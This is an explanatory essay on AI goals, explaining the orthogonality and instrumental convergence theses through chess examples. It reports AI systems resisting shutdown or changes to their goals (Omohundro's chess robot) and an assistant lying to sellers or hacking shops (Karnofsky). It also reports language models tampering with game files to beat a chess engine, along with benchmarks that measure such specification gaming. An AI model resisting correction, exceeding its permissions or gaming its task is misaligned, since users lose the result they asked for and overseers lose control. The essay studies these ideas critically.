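# Why a superintelligent AI might pursue goals that look pointless

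## Final goals, instrumental goals and two senses of "pointless"

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often describe imaginary machines with odd goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) mentions an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that calculates decimal places of pi for ever, and one that makes as many paperclips as possible. In the stories that grew up around such examples, the machine is far cleverer than any human and does enormous damage while pursuing its goal. Many people who hear these stories ask why something so clever would do something so stupid.

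The usual answer rests on two claims. The orthogonality thesis explains why a machine's goal can look pointless, and the instrumental convergence thesis explains why its actions can look pointless given that goal. People tend to confuse these two problems because the word "pointless" fits both. Both claims use a few terms, many of them from decision theory, the study of how agents choose.

### The basic terms

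An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person or a computer program. A *final goal*, often called a "terminal goal", is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants only because it helps to get something else. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives fun and delicious food as examples of final goals. Its example of an instrumental goal is making plastic, which people do because plastic is useful.

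One way to tell a final goal from an instrumental one is to ask whether the agent would still want it if it led to nothing else. A commuter and a railway enthusiast both want to catch the 8.15 train. If the commuter's office closes for the day, she no longer wants to catch it, because the train was only a way of getting to work. The enthusiast still does. Until that morning the two may have behaved identically, so an onlooker cannot infer a final goal directly from an action.

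A *goal-directed system* chooses its actions by their expected effect on some outcome, and changes them when circumstances change. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, contrasts a thirsty animal with a ball and a river. The ball goes wherever someone pushes it and does not come back, and a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. The animal will travel a long way to find a water hole, and if the nearest one is empty it can try another. The definition does not require feelings. When writers in this field say that a machine "wants" paperclips, they mean that it chooses its actions by how many paperclips it expects them to produce.

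Most agents care about more than one thing and have to trade them off. In a conference talk of March 2008, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave the case of a machine that should play both chess and checkers and must decide which to play now. A *utility function* settles such choices. It is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent can then score an action by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

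$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, and *EU* is expected utility. Suppose a woman leaving the house assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 8 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting soaked. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has 8, so she takes it. With a 10% chance of rain, leaving it has 9, so she goes without. Her choice changes because the forecast does, while her utility function stays the same.

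Omohundro argued that advanced machines would come to choose in this way. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles, ending up where he started with less money. No utility function fits him, since Memphis would need a higher number than itself. Omohundro drew on a theorem from economics that an agent nobody can exploit in such ways must behave as if it maximised expected utility. The theorem describes only behaviour, so the machine need not contain a table of numbers. The pressure towards consistency may also be weaker than Omohundro supposed. Bostrom points out that an agent with inconsistent probability estimates loses little by them if it never meets a cunning bookmaker or simply declines to bet. Heylighen goes further and argues that nobody could write down a complete utility function for the real world, because too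 many things interact. It is safest to treat the utility function as an idealisation, useful for working out what a very consistent agent would do.

A *maximiser* is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Someone who needs a kettle usually buys the first decent one, but a maximiser that cared only about the kettle's quality would keep comparing for as long as a better one might exist. A maximiser may not stop even when its target is modest. Bostrom imagines one that aims to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to count them again and again, because each check makes it slightly more probable that the goal has been met. The gains shrink quickly, but the machine keeps checking as long as no other action has higher expected utility.

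The last term is *superintelligence*, which Bostrom defined in 2014 as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest (quoted in Häggström, 2021, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*). A pocket calculator doesn't qualify just by beating everyone at arithmetic, because a superintelligence would also have to outdo people at physics, business, persuasion and nearly everything else.

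### Two complaints

An AI that cares only about making as many tiny titanium cubes as it can would, given enough power, fill space with them. One objection to this final goal is that cubes are worthless, and a sufficiently clever machine would notice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, that a person can be very good at driving without wanting to go anywhere you care about. On their account, the AI isn't mistaken about the world. It can understand what happiness is and why people value it, but it chooses whatever leads to the most cubes, and it correctly predicts that pursuing happiness would lead to fewer. They give the AI a single goal only to simplify the example. An AI with many elaborate preferences might satisfy most of them with the energy of a few stars and still use everything else within its reach to make cubes.

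Their reply relies on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, along which a point can move independently.) Bostrom's main reason is that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, conclude from this that a highly intelligent machine will use its intelligence to achieve its goals and will not decide that they are pointless. This prediction goes beyond the thesis, which concerns only what kinds of mind are possible. One could accept that a superintelligent cube-maker is possible and still think that nobody will build one, or that most clever machines would drop such a goal.

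Suppose people build an AI to calculate digits of pi, and one day it starts buying land and putting up factories. Someone could object to this without thinking that pi is worthless. Real estate seems to have nothing to do with pi, so the machine appears to have malfunctioned or lost track of its goal. But factories can make computers, and more computers can calculate more digits. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses this example and adds that factories would be equally useful to a machine whose goal was to fill the universe with diamond, or to one whose goal was to keep its own reward button pressed and which could use walls and robots to guard it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess-playing robot that sets out to get money, which would pay for chess books and tutors.

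The *instrumental convergence thesis* generalises from such cases to the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Bostrom also infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. His objection is strongest for agents with mixed goals. A machine that cared about nothing except pi would have no such scruples, though it might still avoid theft for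 fear of being caught. How much alarm the thesis justifies therefore depends partly on what else a machine cares about.

The two complaints can arise separately. Most people would think a machine that only counted the grains of sand on Boracay had a worthless goal, but they would understand what its actions were for. If a machine working on a cure for cancer began buying power stations, everyone would approve of its goal but find its actions puzzling. Showing that a brilliant mind could care about pi is therefore a separate task from explaining how factories would help it calculate pi. A superintelligence that only counted sand would threaten nobody, so the alarming stories usually draw on both theses.

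### What "intelligence" means in these claims

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence". Bostrom uses it for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Häggström cites two similar definitions from AI researchers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter measure intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Stuart Russell calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as predicting and steering the world, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* and elsewhere.

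None of these definitions requires an intelligent agent to choose good goals. By these definitions, a man who devotes a first-rate mind to collecting beer mats is still intelligent. If he lacks anything, it is something else, such as wisdom. This makes the orthogonality thesis easier to accept than it may sound at first, but also less informative, because few people would expect skill at reaching goals to determine what the goals are. It is still disputed whether a mind could have that skill to a superhuman degree and lack wisdom.

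Some critics reject this definition of intelligence. Müller and Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), argue that the case for AI as a threat to humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say the claim that AI may escape human control requires general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, so the two cannot be premises of the same argument. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate understanding with acting, since an economist can understand markets without directing them. Heylighen objects to separating intelligence from values. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous quantities of human writing, and he argues that they absorb human values along with knowledge.

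### A short history

The fear that machines might take control dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing raised it, but the argument in its present form dates from February 2008. That month Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives* in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and would acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom's 2012 paper named both theses and credited Omohundro with pioneering the work on shared instrumental goals. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for many people,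 but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. He developed the argument at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, respectively co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that people will, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they build. In the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer readers' questions, including why anyone would imagine a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things.

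## The chess trophy and the chess program

Suppose Ruth wants the silver-plated cup that her chess club awards each spring. The cup is useless. It is too shallow for flowers, and a dealer would pay very little for it. To win it, she spends her evenings for a year studying rook endings, positions in which each side has a king, a rook and perhaps a few pawns. In the deciding game of the tournament, she gives up her queen on move 20 and checkmates her opponent four moves later. She puts the cup on a shelf in her hall.

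Somebody who had never heard of the cup would struggle to make sense of her year. Rook endings have no use outside chess. The queen is the strongest piece, usually valued at about nine pawns, so a spectator who only counted pieces would think she had blundered by giving it up. Once he knows about the cup, he can explain all of it. She gave up the queen to force checkmate, and she wanted checkmate so that she could win the tournament and get the cup. He can also predict things he hasn't seen, such as her going home early on the night before the final. He may still think the cup is silly, but that doesn't help him predict what she does.

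Chess engines, the programs that choose moves, treat a queen in much the same way. According to the grandmaster Luke McShane, a traditional engine such as Stockfish looks ahead through possible moves for both sides, adds up the value of the pieces in each resulting position, and uses those totals to pick a move. There are far too many positions to check them all, so the engine has to ignore most of them. It should ignore moves that blunder a queen, but not the sacrifices that lead to checkmate. A program that treated keeping its queen as a final goal would lose to one that could sacrifice it.

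### Owning the cup and having won it

Suppose Ruth has a 20% chance of winning if she enters this spring, and a 45% chance if she studies for a year first. The cup stands in a cabinet with a weak lock, and she estimates that an attempt to steal it would have a 60% chance of success. Her best plan depends on whether she wants to own the cup, however she gets it, or to have won it. If the outcome she wants has a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0, the expected utility of each plan is its chance of producing that outcome.

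| Plan | If she wants to own the cup | If she wants to have won it |
|---|---|---|
| Enter this spring | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Study for a year, then enter | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Steal it | 0.60 | 0 |

Stealing the cup is the best plan if Ruth wants to own it, but worthless if she wants to have won it, because theft can't make her the winner. Yet her friends at the club couldn't tell which goal she had by watching her play. If the club kept the cup in a bank vault, only the two honest plans would remain, and both goals rank those in the same order. She would study for a year and sacrifice the same queen either way. The difference would show only when she had a chance to steal the cup, and might not show even then. If a year's study raised her chance of winning to 70%, playing would be a better plan than stealing even if she cared only about owning the cup.

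A trophy isn't pointless to a human being, because it brings status. But if Ruth wants the cup for status, then the cup isn't her final goal, and she would be just as pleased with a certificate that impressed people as much. She may want status because it gets her invitations or the respect of her colleagues, and she may want those for some further reason, but eventually she reaches something that she simply likes. Evolution may explain how she came to like being admired, but she doesn't have her descendants in mind when she plays chess. A visitor who didn't care about admiration would find her liking for it as odd as a liking for cups.

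The objection does limit what the example can prove. People understand Ruth because they share her wants, which have a long human history behind them. The example shows that someone can plan well to get something others see no value in, but not that a mind without that history could come to want cups, or that any want could be combined with any level of intelligence.

Another objection is that nobody wants only a cup. Most people in Ruth's position would not steal it, because they are afraid of being caught or because they think stealing is wrong. Both reasons fit into the arithmetic, but only the fear of being caught matters less as she gets better at burglary. Suppose that the club catches her whenever a theft fails, and that she would hate this as much as she would enjoy owning the cup. Theft then scores 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and she is better off studying, which scores 0.45. If she becomes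 so skilful that she succeeds 95% of the time, theft scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and she is better off stealing. A scruple lowers the score of theft even if nobody ever finds out. If it lowers the score by 0.6, a theft that is certain to succeed scores only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is still less than studying, so a strong enough scruple would deter her however good a thief she became.

Ruth's scruples are therefore part of what she wants. She would not acquire them by studying rook endings or getting better at planning. Someone who built a machine to obtain trophies could not assume that it had scruples.

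### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro opened his 2008 paper by asking whether building a chess-playing robot could do any harm. He predicted that such a robot would resist being turned off, gather resources, and try to break into other machines and make copies of itself. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument about the off switch to a single step. A robot that is off can't play chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stay on. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this and could explain it to his friends, but that members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him.

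Omohundro also expected the robot to defend its goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, someone tries to change its utility function so that it will play checkers as well, and the robot resists because it would then play less chess. Suppose it now plays 1,000 games of chess a month and would play 500 after the change. It judges the change by its current goal, so 500 games are worse than 1,000. Omohundro allows for exceptions. A robot that can't pay for its electricity might accept an advertiser's money in return for adopting a second goal of promoting his products, since it would still play more chess than if it were shut down.

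This robot resembles the version of Ruth who would take the cup by any means. Its utility function rewards how much chess gets played, or how well, and doesn't penalize burglary. The scenario also requires the robot to know about its own off switch, other people's computers and the price of electricity, and to have some way of acting on them. Ordinary chess programs lack this knowledge and ability, and only take in a position and put out a move.

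*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the REINS research project at Utrecht University, bases its objection on that gap. A programmer defines a search space, the set of possibilities that the program can examine. For a chess program, this space is the game of chess, and the program's goal has meaning only inside it. More computing power would let the program look further ahead in the game, but the program could never find a plan involving the electricity supply, because the space contains no such plan. The author concludes that Omohundro's scenario is impossible by definition. The author also doubts that current programs have goals, and would rather say that their programmers do. For the sake of argument, though, the author accepts what philosophers call the intentional stance, which means describing a system as if it had beliefs and goals because this helps to predict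 it.

The objection works against the claim that Stockfish would become dangerous on a faster computer. It is much weaker against Omohundro's argument, which is about a robot that can already act in the world, and the post more or less concedes this. It says that a chess algorithm whose search space extended beyond the game could be expected to find just the tactics Omohundro describes, and that no one should be surprised if a military drone that had been taught chess killed its opponent. The post calls this case question-begging because such a system is no longer an ordinary chess program. That is true, but many AI systems aren't ordinary chess programs either, and their developers deliberately give them web browsers and email accounts.

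### Aiming at checkmate

In his essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropist and writer on AI, explicitly extends the chess example to AI that uses a web browser. He starts with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue worked out what might follow from each possible move and was more likely to choose one that belonged to a plan ending in checkmate. Karnofsky says it was "aiming" for checkmate in that sense. He prefers this word to "goal" or "motivation" because it implies less about the machine's inner life.

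He then imagines an AI assistant that can use a web browser and make limited payments from its user's bank account. The user asks it for a great television at a great price. The assistant's "moves" are commands to the browser, and it builds plans out of them as Deep Blue built plans out of chess moves. But a browser allows many more kinds of move than a chessboard. The assistant could mislead sellers in messages, or write software that exploits a security hole in a shop's website. It could do either without malice if it calculated that the lie or the break-in would lead to a cheaper television.

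Karnofsky says that he has not yet argued, at that point in the essay, that such behaviour is likely. He also accepts that a company whose assistant sent deceptive emails would probably notice and stop it. He worries that the company would stop only the behaviour it could detect, so that its training would reward deception that went unnoticed. The assistant might also be aiming for something slightly different, he says, such as a high satisfaction score from the user. This is the same ambiguity as in Ruth's case. As long as the customer can tell a good television from a bad one, buying a good one also satisfies the customer, so nobody could tell from the assistant's purchases which goal it had.

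### Stockfish and the pawns

Yudkowsky uses Stockfish to answer people who say that the solar system is large, so a superintelligence could easily leave the Earth its sunlight. He observes that anyone who plays Stockfish finds it very difficult to take its pawns. Stockfish has no passions, and it keeps its pawns simply because it is good at steering games towards a win. Someone could build a version that gave up a pawn or two once its win was certain, but he thinks that version would be no simpler to build. He argues by analogy that an AI that is very good at getting what it wants will not give up even a little sunlight to people it doesn't care about.

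One reader replied that taking pawns from Stockfish is easy if you don't care about winning, and posted games in which he had captured five or six before losing. Others answered that he had given up his chances of winning to get them, which is a good trade for Stockfish, and that Yudkowsky obviously meant a net gain of pawns. In the game where Stockfish lost six pawns, its opponent lost five, and Stockfish won. A player who only wanted pawns would still have got what he wanted. Whether that is reassuring depends on what happens after the game, and the two sides disagreed about this. Defenders of the comparison said that a player can pursue no further aims once the game is over, and that humans would be in the same position if an AI took all the energy. The reader who had taken the pawns said that Stockfish had not harmed him, that he could take back moves whenever he liked, and that he mostly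 used it to study his own games.

He was right that Stockfish doesn't value pawns for themselves. It will sacrifice them, or its queen, whenever this helps it reach checkmate. The comparison therefore supports a narrower claim, that a very strong player gives up nothing that matters to its own aim. Chess has no bearing on whether sunlight would matter to a superintelligence's aim.

The claim about simplicity is also open to doubt. Another reader sketched a generous Stockfish in a couple of lines. It would give away a pawn whenever its advantage was worth more than 20 pawns and would still be worth more than 15 afterwards. This does add a rule to the program, as Yudkowsky said it would, but some game-playing programs ease off without an added rule. The developers of HexHex, a program for the board game Hex, trained it to maximise its chance of winning and found it difficult to make it finish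 off games it had already won. When the professional Go player Michael Redmond went through games that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, had played against itself, he often found the winning side wasting points near the end, turning a lead of two and a half points into a win by half a point, the smallest margin possible. AlphaGo's training rewarded winning regardless of the margin, so once the result was safe, nothing in that training favoured the better move. A program trained on the margin would keep playing for every point, so how relentless a system is seems to depend a good deal on what its designers chose to reward.

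### Do chess programs have goals?

*Chess bots do not have goals*, an online post, objects to saying that a chess program is "trying to win". After training, the program receives no reward for winning. It doesn't know that the positions it sees come from the same game. If its opponent makes an illegal move, it doesn't claim the win or make an illegal move in return. It never looks for more games to win. The author agrees that on the board the program's moves are well described as aiming at a win or something close to it, but thinks it is a mistake to expect this description to hold anywhere else.

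The argument can be put in terms of utility functions. Let *B* be the set of outcomes that a program can reach through legal moves. One utility function, *U*₁, gives 1 to a win by legal play and 0 to everything else. Another, *U*₂, gives 1 to any game that the records show as a win, even if somebody has tampered with the records. Inside *B* the two are identical:

$$U_1(o)=U_2(o)\quad\text{for every } o\in B$$

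A program that can only make legal moves will choose the same ones under either function, just as both Ruths study rook endings while the cup is in the vault. Training that consists entirely of legal chess therefore cannot favour one function over the other. Many other functions also agree with these two on the board, and most of them are nothing like a desire to win when extended to the rest of the world. The author sees no mechanism by which training would single out the few that are. If anything, training would work against those few, since any part of a neural network that dealt with the world outside the board would be wasted in chess.

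The post was partly a reply to *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A MIRI staff member who had worked on that text answered that, as far as they knew, nobody there believed further training would make a chess program dangerous. *The Problem* used chess programs as counterexamples to two common claims, that AI would never outdo people at tasks requiring thought and that it would never reliably pursue an aim over a long period. On this view, chess programs do pursue goals, and they are safe because they can do so little.

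A chess program has few possible outputs. Each move takes a piece from one of 64 squares to another, which makes 64 × 63 = 4,032 combinations, plus a few for pawns that reach the far side and become other pieces. A person could list them all and confirm that none will hurt anybody. A language model builds its output from tens of thousands of words and word fragments. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages only 20 fragments long, too many to check one by one.

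The post's author was not satisfied, and held that the narrowness of the training mattered more than the number of possible outputs. A language model trained to play chess well could still output any word in the language, but the author would not expect it to develop a wish to win. The author also complained that *The Problem* used the word "goal" some 80 times without defining it, and proposed calling a system goal-oriented if its utility function has a simple description. By that definition, a chess program is goal-oriented within the game but not in the real world, where it ignores many things that would help it win.

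Some chess programs now bait weaker opponents into making mistakes, which the post lists among the things they never do. Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on a neural network, has versions that play without one of their own pieces as a handicap, and the chess website Lichess describes them as constantly trying to exploit human play. The settings in *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* include a high value for "contempt", which makes an engine play as though its opponent were the weaker side. Even the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a match of fast games by 14 to 2 to a version that started without a knight, according to Larry Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura then lost by 9½ to 4½ to one that started without a rook, and was surprised that the larger handicap didn't make more of a difference. He drew a match of still faster games against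 a version with no queen.

However, Leela sets traps only on the board. It has never tried to win by other means, such as phoning Nakamura the night before a game to tire him out, and its developers chose the settings that make it exploit human weaknesses. The post's main point therefore still holds, and it applies equally to the claim that a chess program definitely has no wish to win in the wider world. No observation could show whether a program that can only move pieces has such a wish, and it is doubtful that the question has an answer for such a program. The question can be answered only when a system that can do other things is told to win at chess.

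### Language models told to beat an engine

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, set up that situation. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models to win a game against a chess engine and let them type commands on the computer running the game. The models could enter moves, but they could also read and change the files. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 often tampered with the game without any suggestion that they should. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. "Specification gaming" means meeting the literal terms of a task in a way its author did not intend.

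Honest play gave the models almost no chance. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a test of more than 50 language models, found that even strong reasoning models did badly against engines. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, reached a rating of only 758 on the Elo scale, where the best human players are above 2,800. Under the usual formula, a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent can expect to score

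$$\frac{1}{1+10^{2000/400}}\approx 0.00001$$

points per game, or about one point in 100,000 games. For any system that picks its actions by how likely they are to lead to a recorded win, tampering that works one time in a hundred is about a thousand times better than playing chess. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same poor prospects, and the fact that they began to cheat after a hint suggests that they had not been looking for alternatives until then.

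The models faced the same choice as Ruth at the cabinet, and the ones that cheated acted as if they wanted the cup rather than the victory. This doesn't show that they had a lasting desire to win at chess. The researchers supplied the aim in the prompt, and a model may have understood "win" as permission to use whatever the computer allowed, as a contestant in a hacking competition would. That reading makes the behaviour less sinister, but someone who had asked for a game of chess still wouldn't get one. The result also fits what the MIRI staff member said about chess programs, because Stockfish doesn't tamper with files only because it can't, and these models were able to.

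*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes the chess study, along with similar work by Malmqvist on noughts and crosses, as covering a single toy setting. The three researchers built eight other tasks in which a model could score well by doing something its user would not want, such as reaching a sales quota by recording an invalid sale. All the leading models they tested did this at least some of the time in most of the settings.

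Their results may help explain why the reasoning models in the chess study behaved differently. They compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first on reasoning tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The second model exploited the task more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. This is better evidence of the training's effect than a comparison between o1-preview and GPT-4o, which may differ in many other ways. Prompts mattered here too, since telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of the task, or giving it a way to abandon the task, made exploitation much less common but didn't end it.

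*CheatBench* (2026), a newer test of how often AI agents game their tasks, gives a model White in 30 difficult chess positions that it should win against Stockfish. The model has sixty minutes and may restart up to six times. It cannot type general commands, but it has tools for reading files and sending requests to other programs. A separate judge counts any attempt to get moves from another engine or to write directly to the game's files as cheating. A strong enough player could win these games honestly, whereas in the Palisade study only cheating had a realistic chance of working. However, the instructions do not explicitly forbid help from an engine, so a model that asks for it may have thought it was allowed. That explanation is less plausible for a model that alters the game's files.

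## The orthogonality thesis: intelligence does not fix what a mind wants

A person could play chess superbly and want nothing from it but a silver-plated cup. The orthogonality thesis extends this separation between ability and goals to minds of every kind. In Bostrom's words, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". If he is right, someone who knew exactly how intelligent a machine was would still have to find out what it wanted.

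### The exceptions behind "more or less"

Bostrom wrote "more or less" because he could think of exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal. A controller with a few hundred bytes of memory could not have the goal of creating a just tax system, because it could not store a description of one. Another exception is a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid. It might be highly intelligent at first, but it would not stay that way.

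Stuart Armstrong writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. For example, an agent that wants to impress people who admire inefficiency has a reason to become less capable. A goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe, or twenty years to check, would cripple any agent that had it. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

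He does allow for impossible goals. A mind could set out to disprove a basic rule of logic, and it would then look for an inconsistency in logic, as mathematicians have occasionally done. Yudkowsky is more interested in whether such a goal could be achieved. In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, he points out that nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, no matter how much money they were offered.

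None of these exceptions supports the hope that a superintelligence would reject making titanium cubes as an unworthy goal. Cubes are easy to describe, possible to make, and unrelated to how intelligent anyone is.

### Four claims that share a name

People use the word "orthogonality" for several claims, and they often slide from one to another without noticing. Applied to a superintelligence that wants only titanium cubes, the claims are these:

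| Claim | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Such a mind is possible | A design that would work, even an impractical one |
| It is no harder to build than cubes are to pursue | Reasons to think that wanting cubes makes a mind no less efficient than wanting something else |
| Present training methods can produce it | Experiments on trained systems |
| It is likely | Facts about what developers want, what training usually yields and which systems survive |

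Yudkowsky calls the claim that an agent with any given goal can exist the weak form of the thesis. In the strong form, the agent also doesn't need to be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and building it is no harder than the goal itself requires. The weak form could hold without the strong one, since a cube-maker might be possible but so wasteful that minds with other goals always beat it. Even if a cube-maker is no harder to build in theory than a kindly machine, today's training methods might be unable to produce one. Most of the classic arguments concern the first two rows of the table.

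### The argument from payment

Suppose a manufacturer will pay well for microscopic titanium cubes. An able engineer who needs the money can work out where to get titanium, how to cut it, and how many cubes each plan would yield. She doesn't have to like cubes. *Orthogonality*, a page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, describes someone who desperately needs to sell cubes to feed a family. That person would not give up cubes for something less boring unless it would also feed the family.

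The argument then goes as follows:

1. Some possible mind can work out how to make cubes very efficiently, if the payment is large enough.
2. Its calculations about which plan yields the most cubes don't involve the payment. The payment only gives it a reason to act on the answer.
3. Another possible mind has the same calculations, but they control its actions directly.
4. That mind makes cubes as skilfully as the first, and it makes them for their own sake.

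In Yudkowsky's version on Arbital, aliens pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. He uses it to support the strong form of the thesis, arguing that an agent that simply wanted paperclips could make them at least as well as a superintelligent version of you could for that payment. People trying to make as many paperclips as possible for the aliens would still grow food and study physics, since starving and ignorant people make fewer paperclips. By the same reasoning, a cube-maker would not need natural curiosity to investigate electromagnetism.

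Arbital also describes what would refute the strong form of the thesis. If a mind could keep wanting cubes only if some defect stopped it from noticing that they were pointless, it would be less capable than the engineer, who can admit that they are pointless and carry on. Yudkowsky counts any such difficulty in keeping a goal as evidence against the thesis.

The payment argument doesn't rule out this difficulty, because the engineer keeps going out of love for her family, which a clever person can clearly continue to feel. Critics doubt that a clever mind could keep wanting cubes, either because it would discover moral truths or because such a goal would not survive competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, for instance, accepts that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values but rejects the assumption that a "dumb target" would be stable under open-ended reflection.

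Armstrong turns the payment argument into a design for an AI. Someone with a gun to his head will work hard at almost anything without becoming less intelligent. A single program could contain both the gunman and the victim. One part would measure progress towards a goal and punish or erase the other part if progress stalled. The measuring part could be quite simple, and the other part would only have to care about its own survival. Armstrong thinks this would greatly widen the range of goals an AI could have, because people do far stranger things as a means to something else than for their own sake. For example, they fill in forms, push buttons in sequence and put sharks into tanks.

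The weakness of his recipe is that a clever enough victim would look for a way to take the gun or fool the gauge the gunman uses to track progress. The combined program might then produce high readings on the gauge but very few cubes.

Jessica Taylor raises another objection to the payment argument in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. The payment works by changing what the engineer believes, and her beliefs will change as she gets cleverer, including her beliefs about which buyers are honest and what they will accept as a cube. A mind that wanted cubes for their own sake would have to settle similar questions, such as whether a cube with rounded corners counts. Taylor concludes that increasing intelligence tends to change values without making them all converge. This is a good objection to the view that a goal stays exactly the same as a mind becomes more intelligent, but refining its idea of a cube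 brings a machine no closer to caring about people.

### One planner, two scoring rules

The other main argument starts from how one might design a planning program. Take a controller that has to manage a greenhouse for two hours. In each hour it can run the heater, which raises the temperature by 6 degrees, or open the vents, which lowers it by 3. The greenhouse starts at 10°C. The controller lists every plan, predicts where each would lead, scores the results and picks the highest:

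$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\;U\big(M(s,p)\big)$$

Here *s* is the starting temperature, *p* is a plan, *M* predicts the final temperature and *U* scores it. *U* subtracts a point for every degree away from 22 if the greenhouse holds tomato seedlings, or away from 4 if it holds tulip bulbs, which need a cold spell.

| Plan | Final temperature | Tomato score | Tulip score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, heat | 22°C | 0 | −18 |
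| Heat, vent | 13°C | −9 | −9 |
| Vent, heat | 13°C | −9 | −9 |
| Vent, vent | 4°C | −18 | 0 |

The controller heats for both hours under the tomato rule and vents for both under the tulip rule. The same code lists the plans and predicts the temperatures in both cases. A more accurate forecast or a longer search would help tomatoes and tulips equally, but neither would determine which plant the controller favors.

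Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true for machines with this design, since anyone can swap one utility function for another. He also points out that neural networks, evolved programs and humans don't keep a utility function in a separate component, so the design argument doesn't cover them.

Changing a controller's scoring rule leaves its predictions as good as they were. Yudkowsky uses this to answer the objection that, if we can swap the scoring rule, we could also swap the arithmetic and get a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. A controller with faulty arithmetic would predict the wrong temperatures, so its plans would fail under either rule.

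The worry does weaken a cruder argument, that there are so many possible minds that some of them must want cubes. There are 2^1,000,000 possible minds that take a million bits to describe, so it would be surprising if none of them had a given property. But the same reasoning would imply that some possible minds are brilliant mathematicians who can't add, and Yudkowsky grants that to a sceptic it supports only an ultraweak form of the thesis. One reader of the Arbital entry compared the argument to expecting some whole number to have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers.

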